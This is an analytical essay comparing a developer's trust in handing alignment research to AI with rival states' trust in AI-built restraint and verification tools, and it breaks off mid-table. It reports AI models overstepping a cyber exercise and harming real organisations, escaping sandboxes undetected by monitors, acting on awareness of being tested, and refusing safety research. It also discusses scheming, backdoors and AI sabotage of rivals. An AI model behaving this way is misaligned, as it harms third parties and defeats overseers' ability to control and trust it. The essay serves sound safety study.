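# Trust among rivals in AI-enabled restraint, compared with a developer's trust in an alignment handoff

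## Two uses of AI labour for safety, and who must trust the result

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intended. As systems become more capable, people can check less of their work, and a system with the wrong goals could do more harm. Researchers who worry most about this speak of loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them.

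AI systems can also help with the problem, since they already write code, run experiments and read documents much faster than people do. Developers can use this labour for safety in two ways. They can have AIs research how to align the next generation of AIs, or they can have AIs help slow the technology down by building the tools competitors would need to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. The two uses seem to differ in who has to trust the result. A lab can decide alone whether to trust the AIs doing its alignment research, but a tool for checking rivals is worth little until the rivals accept it. These rivals are competing companies and, in the hardest case, the United States and China.

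### Why AI labour matters for safety

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic had also asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The problem was also a favourable one for the agents because a single number could measure their success,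 which is not true of much of alignment research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model of where such labour could go. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" decide whether that happens:

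- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It widens the range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. It locates the frontier and the edge of the range.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it. It holds the frontier back.

Carlsmith compares this to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the torch that finds it, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the path is clear. The model treats capability as a single line, which Carlsmith concedes it is not, but it shows that research and restraint are partly substitutes, because a group whose safety research is slow can still get through if it is good at waiting.

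More capable AIs help to build still more capable AIs, and this loop is already speeding up the frontier. Safety work would fall behind if it stayed at human speed. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, therefore wants developers to run a second loop, in which safe AI labour improves the three factors, and the improved factors make it safe to use more capable labour. The second loop can either outpace the first or restrain it.

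### Alignment research, up to a handoff

AIs already do some alignment work. They grade the outputs of other models during training, label the inner components of neural networks, and read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Carlsmith expects later systems to carry out the whole research process, from coming up with ideas to interpreting experiments.

An alignment handoff is the extreme case of this, in which AIs do nearly all the work of aligning their successors and humans can no longer check most of it. Some papers call this deference. One of them, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, also counts managing outside risks and making strategic decisions as part of the AIs' job.

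In ordinary use, a cautious developer can assume its AI is scheming (hiding misaligned goals while behaving well under observation) and build safeguards that would hold even then. After a full handoff, no such safeguards remain and the developer relies on the AI for everything. Between these extremes, a lab can defer to the AI on some tasks and keep humans on others. Redwood Research expects avoiding deference to become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. It thinks a handoff is probably the best option left for a developer in a great hurry, though having more time would be much better. It also considers a handoff demanding, since the AIs must be free of scheming and good at work nobody can grade.

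The AIs themselves might provide some of that time. Redwood Research lists "buying time" among the AIs' tasks after a handoff, and mentions coordinating with foreign adversaries as one way to do it. The two uses of AI labour therefore overlap, because an AI that has taken over a lab's alignment research may soon need to persuade that lab's rivals.

### Slowing down, alone or together

Capability restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one actor can practise alone from restraint that requires several actors.

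Individual restraint comes in two main forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, which its leaders said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It did not need any competitor's approval. But burning a lead gives a developer only as much time as it is ahead, and the risks from everyone still racing remain. Anthropic likewise judges that one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint pause would.

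Collective restraint involves several actors slowing down because of some interaction among them, or because an outside authority makes them. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about a government regulating the companies in its own territory, as governments do with aircraft and medicines. No such authority exists between states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. Rodriguez and Cox present a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, that also depends on a verified deal between the two countries, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

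A restraint tool is a technology, often built or run with AI labour, that helps parties agree on, monitor or enforce capability restraint. Carlsmith's examples include AI negotiators that find deals both sides prefer, monitoring mechanisms on chips, and inspections that protect the inspected party's privacy. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that such negotiators might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining before making a proposal. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds AI arbitrators for disputes and AI intermediaries that read highly sensitive material to check a deal but cannot disclose it to the other side.

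That last tool could help a regime both catch cheats and decide whether a project may take its next development step. Carlsmith thinks a workable regime should be able to give this approval to proceed. Whoever gives it may need to read the project's most valuable secrets, and a state would be unlikely to show those to a body that includes its adversary's staff.

It is uncertain how much AI labour can help with restraint. Carlsmith calls restraint an especially political problem, one that depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, and suspects that large amounts of automated labour will help it less than alignment research. If governments could already pause but do not want to, better inspection technology will not remove the main obstacle. Such technology matters most to parties that want to hold back but fear being the only ones to do so.

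### The claim, in its strongest form

Carlsmith's toy numbers show how much depends on that fear. Suppose a country believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush anyway, the country does better by rushing too, because building it first carries a lower risk and, if all goes well, lets the country shape the world that follows. If the rival will hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and it could easily be that no advantage is worth that.

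Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. It is a friendlier situation than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. But it has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one, and which one the parties reach depends on what each expects of the other. A restraint tool is useful insofar as it changes those expectations. (It does nothing for a party that thinks the extinction risk is imaginary. Carlsmith notes that such a party may rush regardless.)

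The claim is that a lab considering a handoff needs to convince only itself, whereas joint restraint fails if any essential rival refuses the tool. The lab owns the model, holds the training records, and can run whatever tests it likes. An essential rival is one that could go on to develop dangerous capabilities while the others paused, and each has reason to distrust a tool that a competitor built.

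Giving every party a veto can make agreement much less likely, as a rough calculation shows. If an agreement needs five parties, and each accepts with probability 0.8 independently of the rest, all five accept only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A single lab with the same probability, deciding alone, accepts 80% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, since one acceptance makes the next more likely and one refusal makes it less likely, but any party can still block the agreement.

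Which parties are essential to an agreement depends on how fast a hold-out could catch up. Carlsmith uses an estimate from Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, and automated research might speed it up. Either way, a small hold-out shortens the time an agreement stays useful, while an agreement without the United States or China would achieve very little.

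The claim applies only to agreements. A country strong enough to impose limits on another through sanctions or sabotage does not need the other country's acceptance, though it runs a risk of war that an agreement is supposed to avoid.

Recent events fit the claim fairly well. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, but each lab computes it on its own private code. According to The Rupture Brief, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this makes the labs' scales impossible to compare. OpenAI could use its own score to decide whether to pause, but a competitor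 could not use that score to check whether OpenAI had kept a promise.

### Trust in motives, trust in builders, and acceptance

"Trust" has been doing several jobs so far, and the comparison depends on separating them.

Trust in motives is confidence that an AI is pursuing the goals its developers intended, even where nobody can check. Parents rely on this kind of trust when they name a guardian for their children in a will, because they will not be there to check on the guardian. A handoff depends on it for the same reason.

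Trusting that an AI is aligned with its developers is different from trusting the developers. A government might be quite sure that a rival's AI faithfully serves the people who built it, and for that reason refuse to let it near a weapons laboratory.

Acceptance is a party's decision to let a restraint tool bind it and to act on the tool's results. It can rest on checks and requires no goodwill. Two chess players who want to beat each other will use the same clock because both can see it and either could have tested it before the game.

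More parties must trust a restraint tool than a handoff, but the difference in difficulty may be smaller than that suggests. A handoff requires one party to have a great deal of confidence in something it mostly cannot inspect, while the hostile parties relying on a restraint tool may be able to inspect it, provided somebody can design the inspection.

### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the ideas in designs for such inspections come from computer security. One party, the verifier, checks the AI activity of the other, the prover. Under a mutual agreement, each party takes both roles.

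A commitment is a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of a record. A writer can give it to a rival without revealing the record. If the writer later agrees to show the record, the rival can check it against the fingerprint, which would differ if even one character had changed. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the commitment was made, but not that the record was true.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it runs and keeps the data hidden from the machine's owner. It works like a locked calculator that two colleagues use to find out which of them earns more without telling each other their salaries. Each types in a salary, the calculator displays only the name of the higher earner, and a certificate on the case identifies the program inside. The colleagues still have to trust the certificate, which in practice means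 trusting the chip's manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says the colours differ. The holder puts the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they changed places. If the friend could see no difference, they would guess right half the time, and the chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After enough correct answers, the holder is convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour.

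A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model, program or chip to serve their own ends. It can stay inactive until it meets a trigger that only its maker knows, so ordinary testing may never set it off. A rival that suspects a backdoor has reason to reject a tool even if it has passed every test so far.

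## What a handoff requires, and whether only the developer must trust it

### What the developer must believe

Before a developer hands alignment research to its AIs, it has to believe that they are not scheming. Redwood Research considers this a large part of the difficulty, but its post on deferring to AIs mostly sets the problem aside. The post assumes that the developer has dealt with scheming in some other way and that the AIs do not behave differently when they recognise a test, neither of which a real developer could take for granted.

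An AI with no hidden goals could still do the job badly. After a handoff, the AIs choose which research to pursue, anticipate new dangers, and decide when it is safe to build something more capable. Training works best on tasks that someone can grade, so a model may do excellent work on those tasks and merely plausible work on the rest. Redwood Research therefore asks for wisdom (sound judgement where feedback is poor or absent) as well as skill. It also wants the AIs to be corrigible, meaning they accept correction from some group of people and leave the largest long-run decisions to that group. It suggests that the group might be part of the US government, which some countries would find more reassuring than others.

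The AIs must also build successors at least as trustworthy as they are. Redwood Research calls the condition of AIs that would do so a "basin of good deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next AIs more aligned, wise and competent at managing the situation, without any of them taking over or causing a catastrophe. This extends an older idea about corrigibility, that an AI that wants people to be able to correct it will help them fix whatever makes it hard to correct. The first generation can therefore have flaws, as long as it will help remove them.

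A toy calculation shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose each generation passes on 80% of its flaws to the next. After ten generations, about a tenth remain (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If each generation instead makes the flaws 20% worse, they grow about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), though the first generation might look much the same in both cases.

Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, though it says this is unclear. It worries more that the basin is very hard to reach. Without a basin, a developer could hand over other tasks but not the task of making later handoffs safe. The developer would need another solution, such as a pause of several decades while people did the research.

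Staying in the basin takes effort and therefore time. Redwood Research measures this effort as a tax, the research effort needed to keep AIs of a given capability in the basin divided by the effort needed to reach that capability. The tax could be negligible, or it could be 10, meaning ten times as much safety work as capability work. Suppose a leader and a rival work at the same speed, the next level takes T months of capability work, and the rival skips the safety work. With a tax of t, the leader needs T(1 + t) months, so it stays ahead only if its lead is longer than tT. If T is two months, a tax of 0.5 uses up one month of the lead, and a tax of 10 uses up twenty months. The AIs could extend the lead by making deals with rivals or sabotaging them, so a handoff with a short lead wouldn't necessarily fail.

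Redwood Research thinks that if the AIs get a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, though it puts a question mark after the number. The condition matters more than the number, because a good start already means AIs that are not scheming and are in or close to the basin. A developer that thinks it has a 50% chance of a good start, and no chance of success without one, should expect to succeed only slightly more than 45% of the time.

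Redwood Research would hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires and no smarter than the best human experts, because smarter AIs are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. These AIs might still run more than 30 times as fast as people, so a one-month lead would allow about two and a half years of work at human speed.

A developer may never weigh these considerations. According to a roadmap from the *AI 2040* project, companies will keep building more capable systems until people are too slow to follow what the AIs are doing. A handoff would then have happened without anyone deciding on it, and without requiring anyone's trust, including the developer's.

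### Evidence about motives

Anthropic's recent models show what sort of evidence a developer has in late 2026. The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic rates the model's risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed but disputed another of the company's risk ratings.

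The rating applies to a model under supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the underlying argument in August for earlier models, combining claims about the models with claims about the safeguards around them. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. A full handoff removes those safeguards, so the case for safety would depend entirely on the claims about the models.

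Anthropic supports that claim with several weaker lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, a look at how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Together these can make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons, but the case is weaker if a model that recognises tests could defeat more than one of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

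When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it moved its rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. One occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the internet deliberately connected and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

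In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem requires a hidden goal, so this does not look like scheming. Both would still be serious in an AI that had to judge whether its own successor was safe, because it could finish its task only by concluding that the successor was safe.

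Newer models do better in tests of related behaviour. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks a model can reach. They left something outside each sandbox that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was also less likely to escape.

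*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the work of a handoff. The researchers placed four older models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI lab, looked for sabotage of safety research, and confirmed no cases. But two of the models often refused the research tasks, and an AI that declines to do safety research is not much use for a handoff, even if its reasons are honest.

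How well these results carry over to real work depends on whether a model behaves the same when it thinks nobody is testing it. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and Anthropic's audit tried to measure how often it acted. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The score doesn't show whether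 the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that its model is scheming, and a schemer would misbehave only in the 4% of runs where it never considers that it might be in a test. One clean run lowers the probability to about 9.6%. A hundred clean runs would lower it to about 0.2%, but only if the schemer took every such opportunity, and a patient one would wait. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks the situation is simulated.

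Developers can also monitor their models at work, but this is getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. A model that can think without writing leaves less to review. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

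In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of the model's runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) judge in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. That is bad news for a developer planning a handoff, because supervised work beforehand is its best chance to learn what its AIs are like.

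### Evidence about research judgement

Research skill is easier to measure than motives, at least where someone can score the result. The Claude agents that did so well in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment were working to improve a numerical score.

It is harder to test how well a model decides what is worth working on. Often its choices can only be compared with the opinions of experts, who could be wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them, and could score the same as a model with poor judgement. A developer considering a handoff has the same problem with any of its AIs' work that people cannot check.

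Some recent evidence on such judgement comes from outside alignment research. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet in the exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. A model like that is very useful to somebody who knows the field well enough to overrule it. On this evidence, a developer could sensibly give AIs a great deal of well-specified alignment research now, but should still choose what to research itself.

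### Who else could stop a handoff

Nothing so far has required another party's consent. Outsiders do review the evidence, but largely on the developer's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. In September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision caused concern in the British government, but Anthropic released the model.

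A government that can block access to finished AI models could presumably also forbid a handoff. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page. A developer therefore needs its own government either to trust the handoff or not to interfere. Officials may not interfere even if they don't trust the handoff, because they may not know about it or may care more about staying ahead of another country.

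Rival states can restrain each other more crudely, by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, physically attack data centres. Because each state can do this to the others, the threat should deter all of them from racing ahead alone.

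A handoff might provoke such an attack, and the developer's confidence in its AIs would do little to prevent it. A rival state has reason to fear both that the AIs will escape their developer's control and that they will remain under it. Better alignment reduces the first fear but increases the second. To Beijing, a very capable AI that reliably answers to part of the US government could look worse than an unreliable one.

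There are good reasons to doubt that the threat would work. A rival can see a data centre by satellite, but a decision to let AIs align their successors may leave no outward sign. If those AIs work 30 times as fast as people, a rival that needs a month to notice, decide and act may be too late. The developer may also have copies of its models elsewhere, so an attack might only delay it. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the target might not believe the threat. It is also unclear which step should trigger an attack, and deterrence works badly when neither side knows what would trigger one.

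A defender of the idea can answer that sabotage need not be certain or final to make a developer hesitate, and that covert attacks carry less risk of war than bombing. But doubts about timing could also make things worse, because a state that expects to be too late once a handoff begins has a reason to strike earlier, on weaker evidence.

Even if the threat is real, the developer only needs a hostile state to be unable to interfere. Secrecy, good security or finishing fast enough could each prevent interference. Joint restraint cannot work this way, because it requires the rival to slow down and stay slow. The original contrast therefore holds in a narrower form, in that a developer can begin a handoff without its rivals' trust if it can stop them from interfering.

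Keeping rivals out has serious drawbacks, and it may not last. A lead shrinks while the developer uses it for safety work, and a rival that steals the model can eliminate most of it at once. Secrecy also makes it harder to bring in outside reviewers, who might catch a mistake the developer has missed.

The public bears the risk of a handoff but has very little direct power over the decision. Even on Redwood Research's optimistic estimate, as many as one handoff in ten could fail after a good start, and failure could mean AIs seizing power or killing people on a vast scale. People exposed to that risk have a strong claim to a say in the decision, even if the lab is privately confident that the handoff will go well. That claim affects whether a handoff would be legitimate, but a lab could go ahead without public trust unless voters persuaded a government to stop it.

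### Rivals after the handoff

Competitors remain a problem once the AIs are in charge. The *AI 2040* roadmap considers a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months and sketches four ways its AIs might keep anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. The four differ widely in what they require of competitors.

| What the AIs do | What competitors have to do | What the plan needs from competitors |
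| --- | --- | --- |
| Share a method for aligning AI | Adopt it and bear its cost | Enough confidence in the method to use it |
| Outrun everyone | Nothing | Inability to catch up or interfere |
| Secure regulation or a joint agreement | Obey the rules or keep the agreement | Submission to an authority or, between states, acceptance |
| Sabotage other projects | Nothing | Inability to resist or retaliate |

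Competitors in a hard race will use a shared method only if it doesn't slow them down much. They may also suspect that one from a rival's AI contains a hidden loyalty to the giver. Outrunning or sabotaging rivals requires no one's trust, but a state practising mutual assured AI malfunction would attack to prevent either. Both also leave the AIs managing a conflict, possibly while they are still improving their own alignment.

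Regulation can bind companies within one country, but the AIs would have to bargain with a foreign state. The lab would then again need a restraint tool that its rival accepts. The lab's reasons for trusting its AIs as negotiators would not help much, since the other state could not examine most of those reasons.

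## What each rival must believe before it accepts a restraint tool

### Whose consent a tool needs

Some restraint tools work without the rival's consent. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and spies can gather information about it, without the owner's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls such methods national technical means. A state can use them on its own to look for large AI facilities, or for odd patterns in energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions. They are much less effective at detecting violations in software, or violations that a government works hard to conceal. Export controls also do not need the target's consent, but they do need the consent of the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them.

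Other tools need the consent of one side, which may give it under pressure. Iraq let in weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, while the United States was imposing sanctions and carrying out limited strikes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists sanctions and visa bans for countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, with stronger measures in reserve. The side applying the pressure reveals little about itself, so the side under inspection has the most to worry about, but fear of the alternative can lead it to accept the tool despite considerable doubt. Carlsmith places international restraint on a spectrum, from terms that one country imposes on the world to terms that every country accepts freely. The meaning of "voluntary" becomes unclear once both sides are using rewards and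 threats.

A tool that runs inside the data centres of both the United States and China needs both countries' consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, and describes only one, national intelligence, as possibly feasible for a state on its own. Both sides would need to vet a device that taps the traffic between chips, for example. Each party is both prover and verifier, so each has to be satisfied independently. Only tools of this kind face the full difficulty of establishing trust among several parties.

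When they can, rivals choose arms agreements that each side can check with its own intelligence. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call these agreements "closed" and those that need the inspected state's cooperation "open". Most Cold War agreements were closed. A closed AI agreement could cover the construction of very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but could not easily cover what the chips inside them do. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace.

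### Five beliefs

Before a government accepts a tool that needs everyone's consent, it has to believe that the tool catches cheating, leaks no secrets that matter, has no hidden function, and judges both sides alike, and that nobody can bypass it. All five conditions are matters of degree.

Each rival must believe that the tool would catch cheating early enough for it to respond. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that an alarm comes too late once a state has trained the prohibited model and copied it. The time available to respond can also shrink during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop developing more capable AI, but their stocks of computing power keep growing, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach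 the leader's frozen level if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began in month 24. Monitoring therefore has to improve to remain as useful, even though the capability gap hasn't changed. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain an agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact figures.

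Inspection could expose secrets besides the models themselves. To check a training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. Daley points out that a rival could learn from these how quickly the inspected state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work. The inspected state must also consider what a rival's future AI might infer from data collected today.

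A monitoring device inside a rival's data centre would be a good place to hide a backdoor, which could copy data or shut the chips down in a crisis. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations, and they want its full design published so that every party can examine it. A party would still have to verify that the chips it receives match the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that rivals have no processor they both trust, and proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking.

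Equal treatment depends on the rules a tool enforces as well as on the tool itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are the same for everyone, but a country with better algorithms can train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. Whoever can update the tool could also change it later to favor one side. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that updates should need approval from a quorum of the parties. With only two rivals, a quorum has to mean both, so each could veto repairs.

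To catch a rival that bypasses the tool, verification has four jobs, according to Baker and colleagues: confirming that the rival's declared work was what it said it was, confirming that the work obeyed the rules, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones. A careful cheat will target the weakest check, so if the four would catch a violation with probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%, its chance of being caught is 30%.

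Research on algorithms is especially hard to monitor because it needs less conspicuous equipment than large training runs do. Carlsmith compares it to the Soviet bioweapons programme, which ran for many years across many facilities despite a convention that lacked effective verification. If states cannot verify a halt to this research, each may expect the others to continue and so continue in secret itself, even while honouring the limits on chips.

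### Catching cheats against keeping secrets

A tool with more access is better at catching cheating, but it can also leak more. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model of this trade-off, inspection must be good enough that a state tempted to cheat would expect to be caught, yet reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe to allow, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

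In the model, if inspection revealed nothing of military use except whether the other side was cheating, the rivals could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the victim would detect cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. On this account, the obstacle to arms control is the other militarily useful information that inspectors see, rather than distrust alone.

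Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. Three historical settings are too few to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, but the arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

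AI data centres look difficult by this standard. They are large and visible, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the military. Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears leaks restricts what it will show, its rival grows more doubtful of its compliance and demands more access, and the fear of leaks grows. Better AI does not simply break the loop, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at inferring secrets from harmless-looking records.

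Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. A tool should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it sees, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the tool collected, kept and disclosed. Daley considers it conjecture whether any design could do this against a determined state. Gan's dates also look optimistic, because Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm from exposed secrets.

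### How much assurance is enough

Even when two adversaries find an agreement that would benefit both, neither knows whether the other will keep its word. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this problem the assurance dilemma. They quote US Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer he didn't know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

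No tool can provide certainty, so each party needs to know how much confidence is enough. Carlsmith's race example can help work this out. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. The calculation also needs a value for each outcome. For illustration, extinction is worth 0, a world order led by the country itself is worth 1, and one led by its rival is worth *v*. A shared order is worth the average of the last two, (1 + *v*)/2. If both rush, each is first half the time. The rival sees the same risks and values with the roles reversed.

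With *v* = 0.4, the country can expect 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if both hold back. If it rushes alone, it can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. If it holds back while the rival rushes, it can expect 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both rush, it can expect the average of 0.50 and 0.16, which is 0.33.

Holding back therefore gains the country 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13 if the rival complies, and loses it 0.33 − 0.16 = 0.17 if the rival cheats. If *p* is the country's confidence that the rival will comply, it should hold back when 0.13*p* is greater than 0.17(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.17/0.30, or about 57%. In general, the threshold is the loss if the rival cheats, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain if both comply.

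| Value of the rival's order (*v*) | Both hold back | Rush alone | Hold back alone | Both rush | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
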